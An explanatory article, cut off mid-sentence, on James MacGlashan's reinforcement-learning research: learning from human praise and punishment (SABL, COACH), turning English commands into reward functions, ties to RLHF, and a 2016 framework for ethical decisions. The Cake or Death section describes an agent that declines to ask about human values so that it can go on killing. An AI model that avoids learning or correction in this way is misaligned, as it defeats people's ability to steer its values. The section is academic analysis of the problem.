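# James MacGlashan on learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning for ethical decisions

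## MacGlashan's career, and inferring a goal from feedback and commands

James MacGlashan is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Someone has to decide what earns reward, and much of MacGlashan's research concerns how a machine could learn this from people's praise and punishment, from their commands in plain English or, in a 2016 paper on ethical decisions, by asking them. He also helped build Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent whose reward a team at Sony AI designed by hand. Nearly all of this is joint work, and Michael Littman of Brown University co-wrote the early papers on both feedback and language.

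MacGlashan earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) in 2007 and stayed for a PhD in computer science, defending his dissertation in January 2013, according to his page at Brown University. His curriculum vitae at Brown lists a postdoctoral post there from March 2013 to March 2016, followed by an adjunct research professorship. He then moved to the AI company Cogitai, his affiliation on *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the feedback-learning method COACH. By 2021 he was a senior research scientist at Sony AI, which in August 2025 listed him as Senior Staff Research Scientist on its Gaming and Interactive Agents team. In Sony AI's *Meet the Team #1* (2021), he said he chose reinforcement learning because he wanted to build systems that learn from interacting with the world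 and with people, whereas much other machine learning makes predictions from "a rigid dataset".

Before Sony, MacGlashan was best known for creating BURLAP, the Brown-UMBC Reinforcement Learning and Planning library, a large open-source Java library. It represents a world as a collection of objects, such as blocks and rooms, and supplies planning and learning algorithms that run on any world described that way. Brown University's *BURLAP* page also lists multi-agent problems and tools for visualising how an agent performs. Sony AI's profile of MacGlashan describes it as one of the largest early efforts to build an open RL library.

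A library like BURLAP was useful because RL results were hard to reproduce. In Brown University's course CSCI2951-F, which used BURLAP, students had to re-create a graph from a published paper. According to the course page, papers often leave out important parameters, and sometimes even the pattern of results can't be reproduced. Shared code partly solves this problem because people comparing methods can run the same implementation on the same test world. RLPy, a similar Python library, offered exchangeable components for the same reason. BURLAP now looks dormant. In mid-2024, Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, listed it with 270 stars and 164 forks on GitHub but no code changes for about two years.

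### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually state an RL problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* credits to Bellman (1957). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after an action), a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

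As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of three cells with a charging dock in cell 3. The state is the robot's current cell. The actions are left and right, and here they always work, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The reward function gives 10 for entering the dock, which ends the task, and 0 for any other move. The discount factor is 0.9. A policy is a rule, often probabilistic, for choosing an action in each state, and this robot's policy is to go right.

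V is the expected discounted future reward from a state if the agent follows its policy. In cell 2 the robot is one move from the dock, so V = 10. In cell 1 it is two moves away, so V = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Q is the same quantity if the agent takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards. Going right from cell 2 has Q = 10. Going left earns nothing on that move and puts the robot in cell 1, so Q = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 1.9 less than going right.

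In a standard RL problem, the designer writes the reward function and the algorithm finds a good policy. MacGlashan and his co-authors instead started with a person who has a goal that the machine can't observe directly. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does, such as a button press, a sentence or a demonstration. It keeps a list of candidate goals or policies, computes how probable the person's signal would be if each candidate were the right one, and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the candidates that make the signal more likely. The inference is only as good as its assumptions about how people give signals.

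### Praise, punishment and silence

Most earlier methods treated a trainer's feedback as a number to maximise, with praise as +1 and punishment as −1. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), argued that feedback is more like a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits. Many dog trainers give a treat for the right action and do nothing after a wrong one, so a missing treat means the dog made a mistake. If a trainer only ever scolds, silence means the dog acted correctly.

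Their method, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), turns this into probabilities. The trainer has a target policy in mind and judges whether the agent's latest action agrees with it, getting the judgement wrong with probability ε. After an action that looks right, the trainer withholds praise with probability μ⁺. After one that looks wrong, the trainer withholds punishment with probability μ⁻. Three responses are then possible:

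| Trainer's response | Probability if the action is correct | Probability if the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Explicit punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

For each observation, every action starts with an equal probability of being the right one. The agent takes the most probable action and waits for the trainer's response. It then multiplies each action's probability by the matching entry in the table and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the trainer presses several buttons in one episode, only the last counts, which lets people correct a slip.

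Take a trainer who mostly punishes. The longer journal version, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, simulated one with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.9 and μ⁻ = 0.1. A dog can run in four directions, so each has probability 0.25. The dog runs left and the trainer does nothing. If left is correct, silence has probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If left is wrong, it has probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. The probability that left is correct therefore becomes

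(0.25 × 0.86) / (0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.14) = 0.215 / 0.320 ≈ 0.67.

A second silence after the same move raises the probability to about 0.93. If the two rates were swapped, as for a trainer who mostly praises, the first silence would have cut it from 0.25 to about 0.05. If the rates were equal, silence would not change it. Explicit praise, however, multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε, here 19, whatever the trainer's habits, because the factor 1 − μ⁺ appears in both likelihoods and cancels.

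SABL needs to know the two rates in advance, and in practice nobody does. A second algorithm, Inferring SABL (I-SABL), estimates them along the way. Once explicit feedback has settled the right action for a few observations, the record shows whether silence tended to follow right actions or wrong ones. I-SABL averages over all possible values of μ⁺ and μ⁻, weighting them by how well they fit the history, and for each observation picks the action with the highest score

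α × (praises − punishments) + β × (silences).

The weight α is positive. The estimate of β is positive if silence appears to mean approval, based on the history, and negative if it appears to mean disapproval. The algorithm alternates between estimating the weights and choosing the actions until the policy stops changing.

Loftin and colleagues tested whether people differ in this way by asking volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. The volunteers came from North Carolina State University and two online dog-training communities. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the screen, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The user could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. A session counted as reward-focused if the user responded to more than half of the correct actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones, and the other labels followed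 the same logic. Of 227 sessions, 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced (explicit feedback for both right and wrong actions), 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. The 2014 paper's table labels these counts as participants, but the two studies had only 169 users between them, so the journal article's label, "training sessions", must be the right one.

The choice of participants affected that result. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on reward alone. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, whom the team did not select for such experience, about 86% of sessions were balanced and 11% were reward-focused. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, against 10 to 14% in the comparison groups. Loftin and colleagues concluded that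 the cry influenced trainers, but their own tests found no significant difference, so their conclusion is better treated as a hunch. Trainers also made mistakes, at an estimated rate of 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk study.

The volunteer studies also compared algorithms. In the first, 71 of 126 users finished training at least one dog. SABL reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers. The weaker of these resembled TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone that learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. SABL ran in this study with equal rates of withholding, which means that it ignored silence, so its lead must come from treating button presses as fallible judgments of right or wrong.

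The evidence on silence comes from the second study, in which 26 of 43 users finished at least one session and most had trained dogs. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy 50% of the time and SABL 23%. The two were about equally fast until three quarters of the policy was correct, after which I-SABL was faster. The delay makes sense because I-SABL needs some settled cases before it can estimate a trainer's habits. Still, the group was small and the problem was easy. It required no planning, because the dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared.

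A harder test used simulated trainers. In a grid of 15 by 15 cells, the agent had to work out which of 48 cells was the goal and which of two kinds of obstacle to avoid, which made 192 possible tasks. With a trainer who mostly praised, I-SABL identified the task after 69 steps on average, compared with 65 for SABL with the correct rates and 153 for SABL with equal rates. SABL with the opposite rates failed in most runs because it interpreted silence after a mistake as approval. With a trainer who mostly punished, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals. However, these simulated trainers followed the algorithm's probability model exactly, and real trainers do not. Some volunteers wrote that they were lenient when the dog was new and began to punish mistakes once it should have known better. Their feedback depended on the learner's current performance, which SABL's model does not account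 for. COACH later started from that dependence.

### From English commands to reward functions

In the grid experiment, the agent had to infer a whole task with a goal, rather than single correct actions. In MacGlashan's work on language, the agent also infers tasks, but from commands. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, set out to teach a robot what commands mean by showing it people's commands paired with demonstrations of the tasks. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014) had described the underlying model in an earlier technical report, *Translating English to Reward Functions*, and tested it on commands from a user study.

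A demonstration can be consistent with more than one goal. Suppose that someone types "take the chair to the red room" and then steers a simulated robot, which walks around behind a chair and pushes it through a doorway. The goal may have been to get the chair into the red room, or to get the robot there when the chair was in the way. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. For each candidate task, the system works out how an agent with that goal would act and how probable the demonstrated path would then be. A robot whose only goal was to reach the red room would be unlikely to go around behind the chair. If the path has probability 0.02 under the goal of moving only the robot and 0.18 under the goal of moving the chair, and both goals were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities after the demonstration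 are 0.1 and 0.9.

Those weights replace a human annotator's labels. According to the notes to MacGlashan's code repository *commandsToTasks*, each training example consists of an English command, a candidate task, constraints on which objects the task involves, and the probability that the command and the task belong together. The task might be "an object is in a room", with the constraints that the object is a chair and the room is red. The system writes the task and constraints as a string of symbols, which it treats as a sentence in a foreign language.

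It then applies IBM Model 2, a statistical translation method from the early 1990s that learns how likely each symbol is to produce each English word, and how positions in one sentence line up with positions in the other. Over many examples, the word "red" appears mostly with the constraint that the room is red, so the method associates the two more strongly. When a new command arrives, the system can compute how probable its words would be under each possible task. The highest-scoring task supplies a reward function, which gives a reward when the task's description becomes true, and an ordinary planning algorithm finds the actions.

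Translating a command into a reward instead of a sequence of actions helps when the surroundings change. A sequence such as "forward, forward, left, push" works in one room with one arrangement of furniture. If the door moves, the same sequence drives the robot into a wall. "The chair is in the red room" remains a usable goal with any floor plan, because the planner finds a new route each time. A robot with wheels instead of legs can use the same goal, since the description includes nothing about the robot's movements. However, the machine needs a model of its environment that is good enough for planning.

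MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated transfer both to new environments and to a robot whose available actions differed from those in training. The code repository gives an accuracy of about 85% for the Mechanical Turk commands, in a simulated world modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban. The system was tested on the same commands it had learned from, so this figure may overstate its accuracy on new ones. The repository also includes a stricter test, which leaves out one example at a time, but gives no score for it.

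The weights can also come from feedback instead of demonstrations. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, 2014) kept the same model of tasks and language but replaced IRL with SABL's model of feedback. A person gives a command, watches the agent try to carry it out, and praises or punishes it. These responses shift probability among the candidate tasks, and the translation model learns from the result. SABL's feedback model can easily replace IRL because both produce a probability for every goal the person might have had.

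Some commands, such as "take three steps north," describe a movement rather than a goal, and a reward for a final state of the world captures them poorly. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017) presented a system for both kinds of instruction. Another successor, *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions*, kept the reward functions but replaced word-by-word translation with a parser that builds a logical expression. The parser's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82 across 23 tasks and 2,037 sentences.

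Large language models have since made most of this method unnecessary for translating commands into goals. MacGlashan and colleagues' system had to learn from scratch, for each simulated world, what "red" and "room" referred to. A model trained on vast amounts of text already has the vocabulary and can turn a single instruction into a goal, or a reward function in program code, without any demonstration. It still has to connect the words to the particular objects in front of a robot's camera. Even a correct translation covers only what the speaker said. Someone who asks for the chair in the red room probably also wants the vase on top of it to arrive unbroken.

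## COACH: feedback that depends on what the learner already does

Some of SABL's volunteers became stricter as the learner improved. If most trainers do this, the same action can earn praise early in training and a scolding later. In a 2017 paper, MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether trainers behave this way, and then proposed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm for learning from trainers who do.

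### Three ways to interpret praise

The simplest approach is to treat praise as a reward to maximise, because any standard RL algorithm can then use it. But people do not give praise the way a reward function should assign reward. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each correct step towards a goal nine steps away, 0 for a wrong step and +5 for arriving. Walking straight there earns at most 14. A learner that steps forward and back indefinitely collects +1 every second step, which is worth about 50 with a discount factor of 0.99, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle, and earlier studies had found that human feedback often produces one.

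A second approach, which SABL and TAMER share, treats praise as a judgment of the action and assumes that the right judgment stays the same throughout training. TAMER compares only the feedback it predicts for the next action, so it does not repeat a loop of actions to collect future praise.

Trainers may instead judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. A piano teacher praises a beginner for hitting the right notes but expects them from an advanced student. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but that might have been because they were tired.

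To rule that out, the team asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

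The team had scripted the dog's moves, so the workers' feedback did not affect them. On its first two walks the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group. On the third, every dog took the alright route. The first step of that third walk was therefore the same in all three groups, but the mean response was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The mean after bad behaviour differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Responses varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 20. Still, whether people tended to reward or punish the step depended on what the dog had done before, which cannot be explained by a fixed judgement of the step itself.

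### Feedback as advantage

COACH models this kind of feedback as the advantage, A = Q − V, which is how much better an action is than what the agent's current policy does on average. Suppose three actions in a state have Q values of 2, 5 and 8, and the agent's behaviour in other states stays the same. If the agent always takes the worst action, V is 2 and the middle action has an advantage of +3. If it always takes the best action, V is 8 and the middle action has an advantage of −3. A trainer who follows this model praises the middle action while it improves on what the agent usually does, and punishes it once the agent usually does better.

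Under the model, praise also fades as the agent improves. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time, and each of the others 5% of the time, has V = 7.55, so the feedback for the best action is now only 0.45. Textbooks on behaviour analysis, the field behind much animal training, similarly recommend giving less praise for what the animal already does and more for larger improvements.

The dog experiment fits the model only partly. A dog that repeats its alright route is following its policy, so the advantage is zero and the worker should leave the slider alone. But workers who saw this dog gave the most negative mean feedback of the three groups, significantly below zero. The model predicts the harshest response for the dog that had declined from good to alright, but that dog did not get it. Perhaps the workers were annoyed, since the scripted dog had already taken the detour twice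 whatever they did. They may also have judged it partly against the best route, not only against its own habits. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but not that it equals the advantage.

### From feedback to a better policy

COACH is a variant of the actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, whose parameters θ determine the probability π(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The critic estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected, and the algorithm adjusts θ accordingly. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer's feedback.

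The justification comes from a theorem by Sutton and colleagues. If ρ is the expected discounted reward, then the direction in which to change θ to increase ρ is

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a),

where d(s) reflects how often the policy visits state s. The agent does not know Q, so it cannot compute the sum. It can estimate the sum from one action at a time, because it visits states and picks actions with the frequencies that its policy implies. Frequent actions would then count too much, so the update divides by their probability:

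Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here α is the learning rate and f is the trainer's feedback. If f equals Q on average, this step points in the direction of ∇ρ on average. Subtracting the same amount from the feedback for every action in a state doesn't change the average step, because the action probabilities sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0. The feedback can therefore average to the advantage, Q − V, instead of Q.

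Suppose the agent gives each of the three actions above a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the standard softmax function. Each action starts with a probability of one third, so V is 5. The agent tries the best action and the trainer responds with its advantage, +3. With α = 0.1, the update adds 0.2 to that action's score and subtracts 0.1 from each of the others, which raises its probability from 0.33 to 0.40. V rises to about 5.31, so the same action should receive feedback of only 2.69 next time.

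With such feedback, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This requires the trainer's feedback to match the advantage on average, for every action, while the policy keeps changing, which is a strong assumption. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy, and in practice can only estimate it by watching. The workers' harshness towards the alright dog might be harmless, because it would cancel out if they marked down every possible action in that state equally. The experiment can't show whether they would, because each group saw only one action at that step.

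Real trainers are also slow. People react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, and a robot may have taken many actions by then. Real-time COACH therefore applies feedback to the action from a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which each older action counts for less. At every step the algorithm multiplies the trace e by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds the latest term:

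e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), then θ ← θ + α f e.

The team trained a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For ordinary feedback, λ was 0.95, so an action's weight halved in about 0.45 seconds. For a special large reward, λ was 0.9999 and the weight took almost four minutes to halve, so one press of its button could reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot

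The published paper compares COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm that learns Q from rewards. In a grid of 8 by 5 cells, the agent started at one end of the bottom row and had to reach a goal at the other end without entering the six cells between them. A program supplied three kinds of feedback, and the team ran every combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
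|---|---|---|---|
| Task: +5 at the goal, −1 on cells to avoid | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Action: the same, plus +1 for each correct move | Failed because of reward cycles | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Improvement: the exact advantage | Mostly poor, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

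Each kind of feedback was designed to suit one of the algorithms, so each algorithm does best with one kind, as expected. COACH's strength is that it does reasonably well with all three, provided that it has a trace for the first. However, the program calculated the advantage from the learner's actual policy, which no human trainer could do. The comparison may also be unfair to TAMER, because the update rule printed for it adds up feedback, whereas the original method moves a prediction towards the feedback it receives.

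For the robot study, one of the co-authors trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The robot learned five behaviours:

- following a pink ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
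- driving to the cylinder

Each behavior took less than two minutes to train and check. The last two combined simpler skills. To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4 to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the two combined ones, and it tended to forget what it had already learned. The team set up a simple case to show why. They used TAMER and many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying, so one small reward lowered the prediction.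 If the predictions were 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward, a reward of 1 could pull the prediction for staying below 3. In COACH, a positive reward for staying makes staying more likely, and giving no feedback has no effect.

These robot results are qualitative. The only trainer knew how COACH worked and used the strategies it was meant to support. The team also designed the image features that the robot learned from by hand. The study shows that an expert can teach a real robot quickly with COACH, but it doesn't estimate how well an ordinary user would do.

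### Deep COACH and its namesake

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, which extends COACH to a neural network that learns from raw images in the game Minecraft. Littman was again a co-author, but MacGlashan was not. Neural networks usually need far more feedback than a person has the patience to give, and most of the changes to COACH address this. Deep COACH stores short stretches of experience, each ending with the trainer's feedback, and learns from them repeatedly. Before training starts, part of the network learns to compress and reconstruct 10,000 game images, which gives it useful visual features without any feedback. The algorithm also keeps the probabilities of the actions close together, so that a few button presses from the trainer visibly change what the agent does.

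The trainers taught the agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Both tasks took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. The original COACH, which used the same visual features with a simpler policy, sometimes got stuck repeating one action. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it stopped often and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned. The trainers were again two of the authors. They completed five runs of the first task and three of the second, with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed.

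Reusing old feedback conflicts with the idea that feedback depends on the policy. In the earlier example, the middle action gets +3 when the learner always takes the worst one. Deep COACH may replay that praise after the learner has learned to take the best action, when the middle one deserves −3. The algorithm adjusts for how likely the current policy is to take the old action, but it doesn't change the trainer's old feedback. Arumugam and colleagues saw brief lapses in behaviour after updates from stored experience and attributed them to forgetting, though outdated praise may have contributed.

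The name causes confusion because "D-COACH" usually refers to a different method. In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) use COACH to mean Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. In that method, a person tells the robot in which direction to change its action, such as further left, instead of how good the action was. D-COACH, its deep-learning version, has a similar problem with stored feedback. Li and colleagues explain that old corrections can become wrong as the policy improves.

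### Is COACH a precursor of RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became widely known through its use in training ChatGPT. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Peter Stone, traces it to TAMER, which Brad Knox introduced in 2008 while he was Stone's PhD student. The article calls TAMER the first RLHF system and COACH a later variant. Stone co-created TAMER and is a colleague of MacGlashan, so this is an insider's account. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also includes both methods in the field's early history, but cites as the primary reference a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents from people's choices between pairs of video clips.

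As Lambert describes the basic recipe, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, an RL algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. COACH differs at almost every step:

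| | COACH | RLHF for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually an untrained policy | A language model that already follows instructions |
| What people judge | What the agent has just done | Usually two complete responses to the same prompt |
| When they judge it | While the agent is learning | Usually before each round of RL |
| What their judgement changes | The policy itself | A reward model, which then scores new responses |
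| If people stop judging | Learning stops | RL continues with the reward model |

"Precursor" fits TAMER better than COACH. TAMER learns a model of human feedback and uses it to choose actions, and Arumugam and colleagues describe the method of Christiano and colleagues as inspired by TAMER. COACH is related to that method, but it has no such model and appeared in the same year.

COACH and RLHF are most alike in the final step, where RL algorithms for language models commonly multiply a gradient like the one in COACH by an estimate of the advantage. They estimate the advantage by comparing a response's score with the score they expected from the current model, so RLHF calculates the comparison with current behaviour that the trainer is expected to make in COACH. People only have to say which of two responses is better, which they can do without knowing what the model usually produces.

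Researchers have also used the advantage to model people's preferences. Most RLHF methods assume that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour collects more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people prefer the one with less regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. Suppose that every step gives a reward of −1, and that one agent takes two steps towards the goal while another takes two steps away from it. Both collect −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first agent has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts a 98% chance that people prefer the first.

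The team tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who compared routes for a delivery van in a grid world. The regret model had a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement is modest, and it comes from a single small task whose rewards the researchers had taught the participants.

Regret is the negative of the advantage, measured against the best possible policy instead of the learner's current one. With Q values of 2, 5 and 8, the middle action's advantage is then always −3, a regret of 3, however good or bad the learner is. Regret therefore can't explain why people rewarded the virtual dog for improving from bad to alright. The two measures may suit different situations, since someone comparing two recorded clips has no learner to encourage.

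Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, applied the idea to language models. Developers usually train a chatbot as if each reply ended the conversation, although a reply can affect what follows. This is hard to justify if the reward model measures only immediate reward, but it makes sense if the reward model has learned the advantage under the best policy, which already includes later consequences. The training code would be the same either way, so this is a new interpretation of the method, not evidence about any particular chatbot.

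The distinction has practical consequences in tasks with many steps. If an algorithm treats a learned advantage as a reward, small errors in the learned model can create a reward cycle, in which a loop of actions appears rewarding and the agent never finishes. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds, comparing this approach with choosing the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the team had correctly predicted which would do better from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total advantage.

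*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) suggests that other signals that change with a learner's competence, such as bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states, may also be closer to advantages than to rewards. It is not yet known whether treating them as rewards makes training unstable. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) handles trainers' changing standards another way, by converting the scores a person gives within a short period into comparisons between pairs of behaviours. The learner changes little in that time, so the person is probably applying much the same standard to both. The method builds on GUIDE, which fits a reward model to live feedback so that training can continue after the person leaves.

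## Ethical decisions when the agent does not know what people value

A trainer using COACH corrects an agent after it has acted, which is too late if the action was disastrous. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) considers an agent that can find out what people value before it acts. The paper belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically towards people.

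They start with the limits of fixed rules. Briggs and Scheutz had designed a robot that checks each order against a list of conditions, such as whether the order breaks a norm, and refuses if it can prove the order unsafe. The robot can't reason about a danger that nobody has put into its rules. MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas, learns from examples which duties outrank others, but people must supply the duties. A neural network trained on labelled dilemmas doesn't need a list of duties, but it can't easily explain its verdicts.

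Abel and colleagues also assume that designers can't write down the right utility function, meaning a reward function that captures what is ethical. The agent therefore has to make decisions while still learning what is good. They suppose there is one "true" ethical utility function, which the agent can't observe directly but can gather evidence about.

An ordinary MDP doesn't allow for this, because its agent always knows the current state. Abel and colleagues use a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one, given the hidden state and the agent's last action. The agent starts with a belief b(s), the probability that the hidden state is s, and updates it as observations arrive. The value of a policy is its value in each possible state, weighted by that belief:

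V = Σₛ b(s) V(s).

The true utility function becomes part of the hidden state, alongside ordinary facts such as whether a room is on fire. Observations about the utility function could come from demonstrations, from praise and punishment interpreted by SABL, or from commands. The agent needs no special rule about when to ask a question, because under the best policy it asks whenever the answer is likely to improve later decisions enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

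### Cake or Death

Abel and colleagues took their first test problem from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which based it on a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent can bake one cake or kill three people. It considers two views of ethics equally likely: one in which a cake is worth 1 and deaths are worth nothing, and another in which each death is worth 1 and cakes are worth nothing. The agent can also ask which view is right, and the answer removes its uncertainty.

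Armstrong showed that an agent whose values change as it learns may prefer not to ask. For example, an agent might judge its future actions by its present values, which are evenly split between baking and killing. If it doesn't ask, it will kill, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking, which it now values at 0.5, or killing, which it values at 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from not asking, so the agent doesn't ask.

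The agent can correct this mistake by judging each future with the values it would hold there, but this doesn't solve a harder version of the problem, in which the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to a cake worth 1. But if the agent's values stay evenly split until it hears the answer, it can avoid asking, kill three people and count this as 1.5. To prevent this, Armstrong required "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action can change, on average, the probability the agent assigns to each utility function. The full condition requires this to hold given any other fact too. Armstrong did not know how to design such an agent, and instead proposed one that is indifferent to changes in its values, so it doesn't resist learning but has no reason to seek it.

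In the POMDP, the right utility function is a fixed fact and the answer is only evidence about it. An agent that is sure of hearing "cake" must already believe that cake is right, so it values killing at 0 and gains nothing by staying ignorant. With even odds, the three relevant policies have these values:

- bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- ask, then do what the answer favours: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

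The agent asks only because the penalty for asking is small. If the penalty were more than 0.5, the agent would kill without asking. Greater confidence that killing is right also makes the agent less inclined to ask. An agent that is 90% sure values killing at 2.7 and asking at 2.8, so a penalty of just over 0.1 is enough to stop it from asking.

The agent also kills three people if it is told that killing is right. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that the model makes killing the morally right act in that case, which is a very odd moral theory. They allow that Abel and colleagues may have meant it only as a possibility the agent considers, or as a joke. The example still tests whether an agent seeks and uses information. But the agent has no other values that would lead it to reject a monstrous answer, so any protection would have to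 come from its prior beliefs or its doubts about the person answering.

### Burning Room

Abel and colleagues devised the second problem themselves. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route goes through the fire, which destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route is safe for the robot, but the object burns with probability 0.05 before the robot reaches it. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot, but it can ask, for a penalty of 0.5. The reward for delivery is 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one. The penalty for losing the object is 10. The penalty for losing the robot is 5 if the person prefers the object and 20 if the person prefers the robot.

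Without a fire, the short route is best and the robot has no reason to ask. The robot must be able to see the fire, although the paper's list of observations leaves this out. In a fire, Abel and colleagues conclude, the robot should ask first. Their published numbers support this only for some starting beliefs. In their example, the long route is worth 5.7, and the short route is worth 6.5 if the person prefers the object or −11 if the person prefers the robot. With no discounting, a robot that knew the person's preference would average 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 5.7 = 6.1 at even odds. Taking the long route without asking gives 5.7, so knowing the answer adds 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 penalty for asking.

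If p is the probability that the person prefers the object, asking is worth 5.2 + 0.8p. This is worth more than the long route only if p is above about 0.63, and more than the short route only if p is below about 0.97. Abel and colleagues don't give starting odds for this problem or a discount factor. Discounting would make asking less attractive.

The published values are also inconsistent with one another. The 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the penalty for losing the object; including it gives 5.2. The 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which assumes that the object arrives even if the robot burns. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which assumes that it doesn't. Applying each assumption throughout gives different results:

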